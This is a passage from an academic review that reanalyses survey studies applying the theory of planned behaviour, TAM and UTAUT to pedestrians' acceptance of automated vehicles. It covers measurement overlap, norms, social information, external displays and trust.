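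TAM has a different problem, because only one question measures usefulness. Random error in a predictor lowers R², and using more items usually reduces that error. TPB had eight items for predicting intention, UTAUT had six and TAM had three. The usefulness question is also about sharing roads, while the intention questions are about crossing them, which breaks Ajzen's rule.

Kaye and colleagues tested only part of UTAUT. They left out facilitating conditions, which is defensible because in the 2003 version these affect use, not intention. They also left out the moderators. Age and gender entered the regression only as additional predictors, and the questionnaire did not measure experience or voluntariness. Venkatesh and his co-authors explained about 70% of the variance in office workers' intentions with the moderators included, so the 43.6% does not show how well the whole theory would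 explain pedestrians' intentions.

### What TPB's lead over TAM amounts to

Kaye and colleagues recommend that future studies of pedestrians use TPB or UTAUT rather than TAM. Their correlation table contains enough information to run further regressions and find out what accounts for the advantage of those two theories over TAM.

If the two norm items, which ask about other people, are added to TAM, its R² rises from 36% to about 42%. Removing them lowers UTAUT's R² to about 36%, the same as TAM's, and TPB's to about 39%. The two items therefore account for most of the ten-point gap between TPB and TAM.

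This is less surprising than it looks because TAM and UTAUT are nearly the same model here. TAM's ease of use and UTAUT's effort expectancy correlate at 0.74. Each scale has an alpha of about 0.7, so the two would correlate at only about 0.7 even if they measured exactly the same thing. These data therefore don't distinguish the two constructs.

TPB's remaining lead over TAM, about three points, arises because control predicts intention better than ease of use does, and that result depends on the confidence item. The three-point gap between TPB and UTAUT could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Researchers who want to predict crossing intention should ask about other people's opinions, but the results don't show that TPB, unlike TAM, describes how pedestrians think.

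### The same figures for users

Kaye and colleagues review earlier studies of users, including Kaye's own work on Level 4 cars. Buckley and others surveyed only 74 people, after a 20-minute simulated drive. Moták and others asked students about using an automated shuttle, and then asked people who had ridden in it.

The largest recent analysis, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, July 2026), applied UTAUT2 to survey answers about Level 3 cars from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. The drivers answered in 2019 and 2020, before such cars were on sale.

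| Study | Respondents | Variance in intention explained |
|---|---|---|
| Kaye and colleagues, 2021 | 485 pedestrians | TPB 46%, UTAUT 44%, TAM 36% |
| Buckley and others, 2018 | 74 drivers | TPB 46%, TAM 41% |
| Moták and others, 2017 | Students; shuttle riders | TPB and TAM predictors 40%; 43% |
| Kaye and others, 2020 | Drivers in three countries | TPB 58–74%, with UTAUT adding 3–6 points |
| Saravanos, 2026 | 18,603 drivers | UTAUT2 83% |

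The figures for pedestrians fall towards the lower end of the range for users. It is tempting to conclude that the theories work about as well on foot as at the wheel. However, an R² in the forties is easy to get from this kind of questionnaire. If k predictors all correlate at r with intention and at r with one another, then

R² = k × r² / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The 28 correlations among the eight constructs in the pedestrian data average 0.54. If every correlation were 0.54, any two predictors would explain 38% of the variance and any three would explain 42%, regardless of what they measured. In the actual data, TAM's two predictors explain 36%, UTAUT's three explain 44%, and TPB's three explain 46%. So most of what the theories explain could come from a general tendency for all the answers to rise and fall together.

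That tendency is well documented among drivers. De Winter and Nordhoff (2022), in *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, analysed 41 items from the same 17-country survey, including questions on usefulness, enjoyment, trust and intention. One general factor accounted for 55% of the variance in the answers, and no other component for more than 4%. Part of the factor seems to be a habit of ticking "agree", since it explained 60% of the variance among people who finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes and 49% among those who took more than twenty. The rest may be real goodwill towards the cars, which people express in answer to almost any question. De Winter and Nordhoff suggest that the factor may shrink when people rate a product they have encountered, and few of the Australian pedestrians can have encountered a driverless car.

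The overlap also makes the 83% less impressive than it sounds. Saravanos reports the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which estimates how strongly two constructs would correlate if the items measured them without error. Researchers often treat a ratio above 0.90 as too high for the constructs to count as distinct. The ratio was 0.97 between performance expectancy and intention and 0.95 between social influence and intention, so these two predictors measured nearly the same thing as the outcome. An ordinary linear regression also predicted the answers slightly better than the full UTAUT2 structure.

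The beliefs that best predict intention differ between users and pedestrians, which even a trustworthy match in R² would not show. For users, usefulness is the strongest predictor. In Saravanos's model, performance expectancy (usefulness) has a weight of 0.38 and effort expectancy 0.05. Logan, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Factors influencing behavioral intentions to use conditionally automated vehicles*, also found that usefulness had the strongest direct effect on intention among 844 Australian drivers. For Australian pedestrians, effort expectancy had a weight of 0.34 and performance expectancy 0.12.

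The results for control reverse in a similar way. Control was the strongest predictor for pedestrians, but *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, a meta-analysis of 107 studies by Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025), found that both control and ease of use had weak effects on whether people adopt the vehicles. In *Autonomous vehicles*, a TPB survey of 254 adults, attitude and subjective norm were associated with the intention to adopt one, but control was not.

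The contrast between users and pedestrians needs some care. Kaye, Somoray and colleagues (2021), in *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, pooled results from 35 articles and found that control, usefulness, ease of use and norms all correlated positively with users' intentions. This can be true alongside the pedestrian findings, as the pedestrians' attitude results illustrate. The studies also include different predictors. Saravanos's model, for instance, includes enjoyment and facilitating conditions, and facilitating conditions overlap so much with effort expectancy that they may have taken most of its weight in the model. A fair comparison would ask users and pedestrians the same questions in one survey, as Li, Kaye and colleagues later did with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

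### Crossing in front of ordinary cars

Researchers used TPB to predict road crossing long before they applied it to automated vehicles. In *Understanding pedestrians' road crossing decisions*, Evans and Norman (1998) gave 210 people descriptions of three potentially dangerous ways to cross a road and asked whether they would cross that way. Attitude, norm, control and self-identity (whether people see themselves as the kind of person who would cross that way) explained between 39% and 52% of the variance in intention, and control was the strongest predictor.

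Kaye and colleagues found that TPB explained 46% of the variance, with perceived control as the strongest predictor. This is closer to the pattern above than to the user studies, where control is often weak. TPB may do well with pedestrians and automated vehicles because it was designed for behaviours like crossing a road. TAM fits less naturally because it requires pedestrians to judge whether a car makes their walking more productive.

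If so, the regression may have more to do with crossing than with automation. A person who feels confident crossing in front of human-driven cars will probably feel confident crossing in front of driverless ones. Kaye and colleagues did not ask about human-driven cars, so their data cannot show how much of the 46% depends on the absence of a driver.

TPB predicts crossing better for some people than for others. Evans and Norman, in *Predicting adolescent pedestrians' road-crossing intentions*, found that it explained only 25% of the variance among 1,833 adolescents. *The effect of age, gender and driver status* reports that it explained less for people aged 17 to 24 than for older adults. The Australian sample included students, so TPB might explain more of the variance in a survey with fewer young people, even if views of automated vehicles were the same.

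The older studies also treat the outcome differently. Evans and Norman saw a high intention to cross as a safety problem and discussed ways to encourage safer crossing. Some of the pedestrians whom Kaye and colleagues count as most accepting may be the kind of people Evans and Norman wanted to cross more safely.

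## Usefulness, ease of use and control when there is no vehicle to operate

Someone riding in a driverless car can do other things during the journey. Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (*Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance*, 2020) surveyed 9,118 drivers in eight European countries about Level 3 cars between April 2019 and March 2020, and 42% said they would use the time for other activities. Of those, 45% chose talking to fellow travellers, 44% going online or watching videos, and 17% working.

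A pedestrian doesn't operate the automated car that stops for her, but she may get a safer or quicker crossing if it gives way more reliably than a human driver would, and perhaps a less tense walk. She gains only by comparison with human drivers, so a robotaxi that merely adds to the traffic doesn't help her. In TAM, usefulness leads to intention because people have to use the tool to get the benefit, and an office worker who never opens a program doesn't save any time with it. But a pedestrian who dislikes robotaxis benefits from their good driving as much as one who likes them. Thinking the cars useful is therefore a reason to want them in the city, but a weak reason to cross in front of one.

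### Rewording usefulness

Davis defined usefulness in terms of job performance. Kaye and colleagues adapted this into the survey item "Sharing roads with fully AVs would improve my walking performance". Respondents could take "walking performance" to mean how quickly they get somewhere, how safely, or how little they have to watch the traffic. Someone who doesn't understand the phrase could choose the middle of the scale or answer from a general opinion of the cars. The average answer was 3.87 out of 7, which is consistent with any of these interpretations.

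The two items on performance expectancy are even harder to answer literally. Respondents rated whether crossing in front of the cars would help them react faster to unsafe conditions. Kaye and colleagues adapted this item from a study of driver assistance systems, where it makes sense because the car warns its driver of hazards, but a passing robotaxi does not warn pedestrians. Respondents also rated whether crossing in front of the cars would lower their risk of an accident. It would raise the risk compared with waiting on the pavement, but might lower it compared with crossing in front of a human driver. Yet answers to the two items correlated at 0.70, probably because many people answered both from their general view of the cars.

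In their 2023 German survey, Nordhoff and colleagues made the comparison explicit. Most of their reworded items begin "If the other vehicles around me were automated". The table shows how they reworded four questions for users.

| Topic | Question for users | How the pedestrian version continues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Using the car would help me reach my destination faster | I would complete my daily commute on foot faster |
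| Safety | Using the car would help me reach my destination more safely | I would reach my destination more safely |
| Ease | The car would be easy to use | It would be easier to reach my destination |
| Enjoyment | Using the car would be enjoyable | Travelling on foot would be more enjoyable |

Respondents had to imagine streets where automated vehicles have replaced other traffic. Pedestrians have the most to gain in such a place, but nobody lives in one yet. In cities with robotaxis, pedestrians meet them among human-driven cars.

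With this wording, performance expectancy was the strongest predictor of the intention to share the road. Its weight was 0.29, rising to 0.37 after respondents had watched videos of encounters with an automated vehicle. In Kaye and colleagues' UTAUT regression, where the questions were about crossing in front of the car, the weight was only 0.12. So how much usefulness matters seems to depend on the question.

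The models also differ in their other predictors. A car is easy to use if it takes little effort, but the ease item in the table is about an easier journey on foot, which is a benefit. In the German answers, the items on ease, enjoyment, comfort and safety clustered with those on usefulness, and Nordhoff and colleagues called the cluster performance expectancy. Kaye and colleagues kept effort expectancy as a separate predictor, which overlaps with performance expectancy in the variance it explains.

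The published correlations show how much this matters. With only two predictors, the standardised weight of the first is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with intention and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If performance expectancy and other people's opinions are the only predictors, the weight of performance expectancy is 0.29 in the Australian data and 0.33 in the German data. The German figure could easily be off by 0.16, since only 136 people answered. Most of the gap between the surveys therefore disappears once effort expectancy is out of the Australian model. The rewording mattered mainly because it changed which beliefs counted as usefulness.

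### Enjoyment

For a time, hedonic motivation (the pleasure of using a technology) looked like the main reason people would want to use automated vehicles. In her dissertation *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, Nordhoff (2020) found that it was the strongest predictor of intention among people who had ridden in an automated shuttle, ahead of performance expectancy and social influence. It was also the strongest predictor in the eight-country survey of drivers.

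A later survey, reported by Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues in *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, did not repeat the result. It covered 9,339 drivers in nine countries in February 2021. Performance expectancy had a weight of 0.36 and hedonic motivation 0.06. The researchers suggest that differences in the sample, design and questions may explain the change. Another likely reason is that the two constructs overlap. Each correlated with intention at 0.72 and with the other at 0.73, so a small change in the items could shift most of the weight from one to the other. It is therefore unclear, even for users, whether enjoyment matters more than usefulness.

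Enjoyment is a hard construct to apply to pedestrians, because people sometimes take a ride for fun but usually cross a road to reach a destination. For a pedestrian, enjoyment could mean a more pleasant walk among calmer traffic, or curiosity about a car with an empty driver's seat. It could also mean the fun of making the car stop, which would raise crossing intention for a reason cities would not welcome.

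The surveys cover only how pleasant the walk is, and they measure it under other constructs. Kaye and colleagues included the word pair unpleasant/pleasant in their measure of attitude. Nordhoff and colleagues planned to test hedonic motivation separately in Germany but could not, because its items merged with those for usefulness, which they called performance expectancy. Of the ten items they kept for that construct, the one on travelling more enjoyably had the highest loading.

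### Ease of use as reading the car

In the eight-country survey, 71% of drivers expected a Level 3 car to be easy to use. They could imagine learning when to switch the system on and how to take over. A pedestrian, who does not operate the car, has to judge whether it has noticed her, whether it will stop, and when it is safe to cross.

Pedestrians already have much of the skill they need to cross in front of an automated vehicle. Anna Marie Harkin explains in *Interaction at Intersections* that a vehicle's motion, such as slowing down to give way, is crucial to how pedestrians and cyclists deal with both automated and human-driven vehicles. Kaye and colleagues cite an experiment in which the operator hid in a car-seat costume so that the car appeared driverless. Participants said the car's speed was the most important information for deciding when to cross.

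In Nordhoff's dissertation, some passengers on a test ride in an automated vehicle expected to be cautious about crossing in front of one, because they did not trust its behaviour and could not make eye contact with a driver. A person can find an automated vehicle easy to ride in and still have trouble interpreting its behaviour as a pedestrian.

"Ease" for pedestrians therefore mixes up at least three beliefs:

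- Understanding is knowing what the car is about to do.
- Effort is how much attention and trouble the encounter takes.
- Control is being able to get across, and being free to decide whether to.

Understanding a car, being able to cross and finding the crossing easy don't always go together. A pedestrian who sees that a car is not going to slow down understands it perfectly, but she can't cross. When cars have a red light, she can cross without knowing how their software works. A man with a bad hip may read the car correctly and still find the crossing exhausting.

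Kaye and colleagues' questionnaire doesn't separate understanding, effort and control. Their ease-of-use items cover both understanding (whether the interaction would be "clear and understandable") and effort (whether it would be difficult). Their effort expectancy items cover learning to interact with the cars and the difficulty of crossing, which is close to control. The table shows the correlations between the constructs before and after a standard correction for measurement error, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas.

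| Pair of constructs | Correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use and effort expectancy | 0.735 | 1.04 |
| Control and effort expectancy | 0.606 | 1.07 |
| Control and ease of use | 0.572 | 1.02 |

No true correlation can exceed 1, so the correction is too large. One reason is that alpha underestimates the reliability of a scale whose items measure different things, as the two control items do. Another is that ease of use and effort expectancy each include a reversed item with the word "difficult", so some of the correlation between them comes from the shared wording. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that these answers reflect three distinct beliefs. Pedestrians may still hold more than one belief, but these six questions don't measure them separately.

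Better questionnaires would have separate questions about the car's behaviour, the pedestrian's attention and her ability to cross. For example, respondents could rate "I would know whether the car was going to stop", "I could work out what the car was doing at a glance" and "I could get across before the car reached me". Motamedi and colleagues do measure understanding as a separate construct.

### Control that depends on the car

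Ajzen's distinction between control over a behaviour and control over its outcome is harder to draw for crossing a road than for most behaviours. Pedestrians control whether they step off the kerb, but they may need the car to slow down to reach the other side.

How much a pedestrian depends on an approaching car varies with its distance. At 1.2 metres per second, a pedestrian needs about 2.9 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, and a car travelling at a constant 30 km/h covers 24 metres in that time. The pedestrian can clear the lane without the car's help if it is further away than that, but otherwise needs it to brake or steer around them. For someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second, the limit is 36 metres.

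Respondents in the German survey watched videos of a car approaching at about 30 km/h. The videos faded to black when the car was 11 metres away. At a constant speed, it would have arrived 1.3 seconds later, so anyone willing to cross at that point was relying on it to stop.

A fast walker who picks large gaps and a slow walker who believes that the car will brake can therefore both give a high rating to Kaye and colleagues' item about being confident of crossing in front of the cars. Only the fast walker is expressing control in Ajzen's sense, because the slow walker's confidence comes from trust in the car. Both might also agree with the other control item, that crossing is mostly up to them.

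A driver in a Level 3 car can take the wheel back, but a pedestrian cannot override the car. Kevin Harkin writes that pedestrians' and cyclists' safety depends on vehicles behaving predictably and comprehensibly. Nordhoff and colleagues included an item about fearing that the vehicle "would make decisions that I cannot change", which they counted as a sign of low trust. For a pedestrian, it could equally measure low control.

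The pedestrian's dependence on the car also weakens the direct link between perceived control and behaviour in the theory of planned behaviour (TPB). Ajzen expected perceived control to predict behaviour directly only as far as it is realistic. A new skier learns how good he is by skiing, but a pedestrian's sense of control is realistic only if she is right about the car's software, which she can't inspect and which the company can change with an update.

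### What could make crossing easier

To measure facilitating conditions, Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues asked drivers whether they could acquire the necessary knowledge, get help from friends, family or car dealers, and read the manual. They kept only the knowledge item after factor analysis, and its weight was 0.03. They suggest that drivers may expect to need little support with a car that does most of the driving.

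Neither Kaye and colleagues nor Nordhoff and colleagues measured facilitating conditions for pedestrians. The obvious candidates are zebra crossings, traffic lights, traffic islands, rules that give pedestrians priority, and external displays on the vehicles. Unlike a driver's knowledge, these depend on the street or the vehicle. A questionnaire would have to specify the street, since one respondent may live near a signalled crossing and another on a four-lane road without one. Most of these conditions also help pedestrians cross in front of any car, so finding that they matter would show little about automation.

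Kaye and colleagues cite experiments in which external displays, a feature specific to automated vehicles, improved pedestrians' sense of safety and made them more likely to cross. In the experiment with the hidden operator, participants rated text displays as the most effective, followed by symbols and then animated eyes. Participants in another study preferred direct advice, such as "go ahead", to information about what the vehicle was doing.

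But a display also gives pedestrians something new to interpret. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, a laboratory study with videos, notes that researchers have rarely studied unlit displays. Someone who has learned that a lit display means "I am stopping" may take the absence of a light to mean that the car will not stop, that its display is broken, or that it has no display. So although a lit display can make crossing easier, it can also make crossing harder when a later car shows no light.

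If displays work by making the car easier to understand, they should affect pedestrians' intention mainly through perceived ease of use. Similarly, Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues found that drivers who felt they had the necessary resources also expected the car to be easier to use.

### Older pedestrians in Wuhan

Liu, Ouyang and Wu (2026) surveyed 750 people aged 60 or over in Wuhan in June and July 2024 for *Exploring the Influence of Digital Competence on Older Pedestrians' Engagement*. The city then had nearly 500 automated vehicles on more than 3,000 kilometres of road. Interviewers found respondents in places such as parks, community centres and transport hubs. Unlike the Australian survey, this one excluded anyone who had never encountered an automated vehicle while walking, although having seen one once was enough. The survey took place well before the vehicle failures in Wuhan that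 led China to suspend its authorisation of robotaxis.

The questionnaire combined TAM with a pedestrian behaviour questionnaire, in which people report how often they break rules, make mistakes, get distracted, behave aggressively or behave considerately. Liu and colleagues worded the TAM questions for people on foot, for instance "It is easy for me to interact with AVs while walking". Their structural equation model gave these paths:

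| From | To | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | Usefulness | 0.446 |
| Ease of use | Attitude | 0.343 |
| Usefulness | Attitude | 0.284 |
| Usefulness | Intention | 0.182 |
| Attitude | Intention | 0.278 |

All five paths are significant. Ease of use has no direct path to intention in this model, but multiplying the path coefficients along each of its three indirect routes and adding the products gives a total effect of 0.21, compared with 0.26 for usefulness. TAM's structure fits the answers of pedestrians who have encountered automated cars, and ease of use matters nearly as much to them as usefulness.

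The wording of the questionnaire items limits what this shows. Respondents rated usefulness by whether sharing roads with the cars can make transport more efficient, reduce accidents and "meet individual travel needs". In a city with a robotaxi service, people probably think of riding when they read about travel needs. Liu and colleagues also counted "I enjoy walking on roads where AVs are present" as an attitude item, so enjoyment is again not measured as a separate construct. The intention items are about walking on roads where the cars operate, which many residents can hardly avoid.

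Liu and colleagues then asked respondents how willing they were to walk on such roads, first in general and then if the car had an external display. Respondents saw example messages such as "Stopping" and "Please cross". The coefficients below come from a separate regression for each question, and asterisks mark the significant ones.

| Predictor | No display mentioned | With display |
|---|---|---|
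| Usefulness | 0.149 | 0.253* |
| Ease of use | 0.237* | 0.013 |
| Attitude | 0.127 | 0.088 |
| Intention | 0.149 | −0.060 |
| Considerate behaviour | 0.160* | −0.152* |
| Mistakes | 0.246* | 0.049 |

The question specified a "clear and understandable" display, so respondents who find the cars hard to read were told to assume that they wouldn't be. This removes much of the reason for ease of use to make a difference, so the result doesn't show that displays in general make ease matter less and usefulness matter more. The change in the coefficient (0.22, with a standard error of about 0.16) is also within the range of chance if the two estimates are treated as independent.

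The results for considerate behaviour are more puzzling. Liu and colleagues expected considerate pedestrians to be more willing to share the road. These pedestrians had lower intentions in the structural model (−0.163). They were more willing in the question without a display and less willing in the question with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety-conscious people may find displays confusing. But the items measure courtesy more than caution: walking in single file, keeping to the right, giving way to vehicles, and thanking drivers who yield, which is not possible when the car has no driver.

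There are other reasons to be cautious about the data. Intention did not significantly predict willingness in either regression, although the intention item "I would try walking on roads where AVs are operating" is nearly the same question as the outcome. The sample description lists 542 car owners and 408 people without a car, a total of 950, but Liu and colleagues surveyed 750 people. The paths between ease, usefulness and attitude are consistent with other TAM research, but the coefficients that change sign are too unstable to guide the design of displays.

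Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in digital competence, which they measured with five yes/no questions about smart devices and internet use. Only 31% of respondents owned and used a smart device. The regressions allowed average willingness to differ between people with low, medium and high competence, and it did. Liu and colleagues conclude that more competent people are more willing, but the figures they report for this effect show only how much the groups differ, not which group is more willing. Being good with a smartphone may help someone read a message on the front of a car, but it is not obvious that it helps them judge whether the car is slowing down.

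## Other people's opinions and other people's actions

Subjective norm is what a person believes those close to them would approve of. The concept suits decisions such as buying a car, because buyers can discuss the choice with their family for weeks and their neighbours will see the car. A pedestrian may have two seconds to decide whether to cross, usually without family present, but can see whether other pedestrians have stepped off the kerb. Motamedi and colleagues call this social information, which they define as the effect of other pedestrians' crossing decisions on one's own.

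Other people's opinions can still influence pedestrians through habit. A daughter may wait until the car has stopped because her mother's warnings made it a habit, even if she doesn't think of her mother at the time. Questionnaire respondents also have much more than two seconds to think about their families, so norms may be better predictors of a stated intention to cross than of actual crossing.

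### Surveys that disagree

Norm had the second-largest weight in Kaye and colleagues' TPB regression (0.32), and norms also mattered in Li, Kaye and colleagues' Queensland survey and Nordhoff and colleagues' German one. But in *Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Marcus, Muldoon and Motamedi found that social norm had no significant relationship with anything in their model. They had extended TPB with safety, trust, compatibility (how well the cars would fit existing streets and crossing habits) and understanding, and also considered respondents' innovativeness and usual behaviour as pedestrians.

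Motamedi and colleagues, from the same group, call that study preliminary and note that it did not validate the framework. They suggest that people at the roadside consider what others are doing more than what others will think of them. They therefore replaced norm with social information in their own survey, whose respondents were mostly in the United States. Social information had a small but significant weight on crossing intention (0.115), compared with 0.647 for attitude and 0.242 for control.

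### Being open to influence is not the same as being influenced to cross

According to Motamedi and colleagues, the 2024 study defined social norm by how much weight a pedestrian gives to the views of people close to her when she thinks about crossing. That is only half of what Ajzen meant. In his theory, subjective norm depends on what each important person or group would think of the behaviour (n) and on how much the respondent wants to comply with them (m):

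SN ∝ Σ nᵢmᵢ

Suppose Nadia and Omar both care a great deal about their families' opinions (m = 6 out of 7). Nadia's family thinks crossing in front of a driverless car is fine (n = +2), and Omar's thinks it is reckless (n = −2). The product is +12 for Nadia and −12 for Omar, so the norm raises her intention to cross and lowers his. They would score the same on a question about how much they value their families' opinions. If the 2024 items followed the definition, they could have shown no relationship with intention even if families strongly influenced everyone.

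Social information has the same flaw, because it measures how much other people's decisions affect a respondent without specifying what those decisions are. Someone who always copies others will cross or wait depending on what the others do. The measure doesn't show which of these respondents had in mind, so it is hard to see why a high score should go with a greater intention to cross.

Social information correlated with intention at 0.476, so by itself it would explain 23% of the variance in intention. But the published correlations imply that adding it to attitude and control raises R² by only about one percentage point, because attitude correlates with intention at 0.863 and leaves little variance for other predictors to explain. If control were the only other predictor, the weight of social information would be about 0.25, twice the published weight.

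The relationship may be positive because respondents pictured other people crossing, since the questionnaire was about crossing. Alternatively, people who like the cars, or who tend to tick "agree", may have given higher answers throughout. These explanations can be checked against Motamedi and colleagues' hypotheses. They expected people who find the cars safe, trustworthy, compatible and understandable to depend less on what other pedestrians do, so all four paths to social information should have been negative.

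| Predictor of social information | Path | p | Correlation with social information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.034 | 0.873 | 0.404 |
| Trust | 0.214 | 0.058 | 0.420 |
| Compatibility | 0.274 | 0.015 | 0.437 |
| Understanding | 0.052 | 0.705 | 0.391 |

Only one of the paths is significant, and it is positive. These figures contradict Motamedi and colleagues' statement that greater trust and perceived safety went with less reliance on social cues. The four correlations are all close to 0.4, as expected if people with a generally favourable view of the cars gave higher scores on every measure. The weight of 0.115 is therefore weak evidence that people follow one another across the road.

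### What the Australian norm score contains

Only one of Kaye and colleagues' two norm items was about crossing. The other was about whether people important to the respondent view the cars favourably, which is an opinion of the technology. A father may have a good opinion of automated cars and still want his daughter to wait for a gap in traffic before she crosses.

In Australia at the time, few families probably had any opinion about crossing in front of a driverless car. Respondents had to guess, and the easiest guess was that their friends agreed with them. The norm score would then partly measure the respondent's own attitude, and it would predict intention even if other people had no influence. Something similar may happen among users, since in Saravanos's analysis of drivers, social influence was almost indistinguishable from the intention to use the car.

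A better test would survey pairs of friends or relatives separately. If a woman's intention depends on her brother's actual opinion, and not only on what she assumes he thinks, the case for influence is stronger. Such a survey would be most useful in a city with robotaxis, where families have had reason to talk about them.

The two norm items have low reliability, with an alpha of 0.61. Random error in a scale normally weakens its relationship with the outcome, so this could help to explain a null result for norm but not a strong one. Error in the other predictors can instead strengthen norm's relationship with the outcome. The control items are even less consistent than the norm items, and norm and control correlate at about 0.43, going by the published weights. When the control score does not fully capture how much control respondents feel they have, the norm coefficient may include some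 of the effect it misses.

The size of this effect depends heavily on how unreliable the control scale is. In a regression with only norm and control, norm has a weight of 0.36. After the standard correction for measurement error, the weight is about 0.33 if the control scale's reliability is 0.6, and about zero if it is 0.45, the scale's alpha. Since alpha probably understates the reliability of the control items, 0.33 is more plausible than zero. But the Australian data can't show whether norm would matter a good deal or hardly at all if control were measured properly.

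Even if norms have a real influence, they may affect whether people approve of automated vehicles more than whether they cross in front of them. People debate whether robotaxis belong in their city much as they discuss a purchase, over a long time and in front of others. Harkin criticises the research for focusing on isolated encounters, which gives little insight into how broader social judgements shape acceptance. Subjective norm may predict reasonably well whether residents tolerate the cars, while social information may be more relevant to whether they step out.

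### Following others across the road

The evidence that pedestrians respond to one another comes from ordinary traffic. In *Collective behavior in road crossing pedestrians*, Faria, Krause and Krause (2010) watched pedestrians at a road in Leeds and found that they were 1.5 to 2.5 times more likely to cross if the person next to them had started to.

It is hard to show that such a pattern comes from copying because, as Motamedi and colleagues point out, two people may be responding to each other or to the same situation. Suppose two strangers ignore each other, and there is a gap in the traffic in one second out of five. Each of them steps out with a probability of 60% in a second with a gap and 5% in a second without one, or 16% on average. But in a second when one steps out, the other does so with a probability of 46%, compared with 10% when the first stays put. An observer who ignored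 the traffic would wrongly conclude that stepping out makes a neighbour four and a half times as likely to follow.

The presence of other people can also discourage pedestrians from crossing on red. Rosenbloom (2009), in *Crossing at a red light*, unobtrusively observed 1,392 pedestrians at a crossing between 7:30 and 8:30 a.m. Those who arrived during a red light were more likely to cross on red when fewer people were waiting at the kerb. Men crossed on red more often than women. Rosenbloom relates the result to social control, the idea that people follow rules when others can see them, and suggests using this in media campaigns.

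Copying would produce the same pattern, since people who wait also set an example. Traffic may contribute too. During a long gap, people cross on red and leave the kerb emptier for the next arrival, who sees the same gap. Whatever the cause, the direction of the result matters for surveys about automated vehicles. If a crowd can make crossing either more or less likely, a questionnaire has to specify what the crowd is doing.

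Following another pedestrian into the road may make more sense when an automated vehicle reliably gives way. Tom walks out wherever he likes because he knows the car has to stop, while Ruth never steps in front of a moving car. Once Tom has stopped a robotaxi, Ruth can cross in front of it without breaking her rule. An observer would count two crossings, but Ruth's opinion of the car, her trust in it and her intention to cross in front of a moving one have not changed. Counts of crossings in a busy street may therefore reflect the boldness of a few people more than most people's acceptance of the vehicles.

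How much people follow other people probably varies between countries. Motamedi and colleagues cite an intercultural study by Lanzer and others (2020) as evidence that traffic law and cultural norms greatly affect what pedestrians do, and they warn against generalising from their mostly American sample. Researchers asked about norms differently in each country, however, so wording rather than culture could entirely explain why norms appeared to matter to Australians and Germans but not to Americans.

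### When the car has a display

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied other people's behaviour together with automated vehicles in *Crossing roads in a social context*. Motamedi and colleagues report that pedestrians in this study relied less on social information when the vehicle had an external display.

That is what we would expect if pedestrians treat their neighbours' actions as evidence about the car. Suppose a woman gives an approaching car even odds of stopping, and knows that people step out four times as often in front of a car that is stopping as in front of one that isn't. When her neighbour steps out, the odds become 4 to 1, and her estimate rises from 50% to 80%. If the car also has a display that is 50 times as likely to light up when the car is stopping as when it isn't, the display alone raises her estimate to 98%. Her neighbour's step then adds only 1.5 percentage points,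 or nothing if he stepped out because he had read the display himself.

By the same logic, people who find the cars easy to understand should pay less attention to other pedestrians. Motamedi and colleagues found no such link in their survey, which had no displays. The two results are compatible, because adding a display to a car changes the information people have, whereas a comparison between people who feel they understand the cars and people who don't also reflects differences in goodwill.

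In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) tested a display based on the designs from the 2024 study. The display combined text, a speedometer, a pedestrian silhouette, a label identifying the car as automated, and a loudspeaker. They gave 153 people a written description of an automated car approaching a zebra crossing without traffic lights, and then the same description with the display added.

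| Response | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Cross immediately | 1 person | 13 people |
| Cross once sure the car has detected me | 33 | 43 |
| Wait for the car to stop, then cross in front | 63 | 46 |

The shift is statistically significant, but the test treats the answers as if they came from two separate groups, and everyone saw the version without a display first. No response option involved other pedestrians, so the experiment can't show whether the display replaced information people would otherwise take from those around them.

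Displays raise problems when several people are waiting to cross. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reviews research on these problems from 2014 to 2022. A car may show "Please cross" because it has detected a man on its left, but a woman on its right may read the same words and walk towards a lane where a human driver is not slowing down. Marcus and colleagues mention a related warning from earlier research that a car giving advice may not have detected some other danger, and that it is safer for the car to indicate what it is going to do. People who never saw the display may also follow someone who misread it.

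## Trust, perceived safety and other added constructs

The original acceptance theories have no term for the danger that the car will hit the pedestrian. TAM and UTAUT come from research on office software, where a bad choice wastes some of a worker's time. In TPB, danger affects intention indirectly, because someone who expects to get hurt will have an unfavourable attitude towards crossing. Ajzen also left TPB open to further predictors, provided that they explain intention beyond attitude, norm and control.

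Most researchers who study pedestrians have therefore added constructs, usually trust, perceived safety (or its opposite, perceived risk) and compatibility with existing traffic. Kaye and colleagues did not, and their questionnaire covers danger in odd places. The word pair "unsafe/safe" counts towards attitude, and an item about the risk of an accident counts towards performance expectancy, which is normally about productivity.

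### What the added constructs mean

Most researchers define trust as Lee and See (2004) do in *Trust in automation*, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. An agent here is a machine or a person acting on her behalf. A robotaxi acts on behalf of its passenger, not the pedestrian in its path, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2023) still apply the definition to pedestrians in *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*. It fits if the pedestrian's goal is to reach the other side unhurt, since she may depend on the car for that once she has stepped into the road.

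Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A pedestrian can trust a car while she stands on the pavement, but she relies on it only if she steps into a gap so short that the car must brake. Adding trust to TPB therefore puts two attitudes in the model, one towards the car and one towards crossing.

Perceived safety is how safe a person expects the crossing to be, and compatibility is how well she thinks the cars fit the existing streets and her own habits. The three constructs can come apart:

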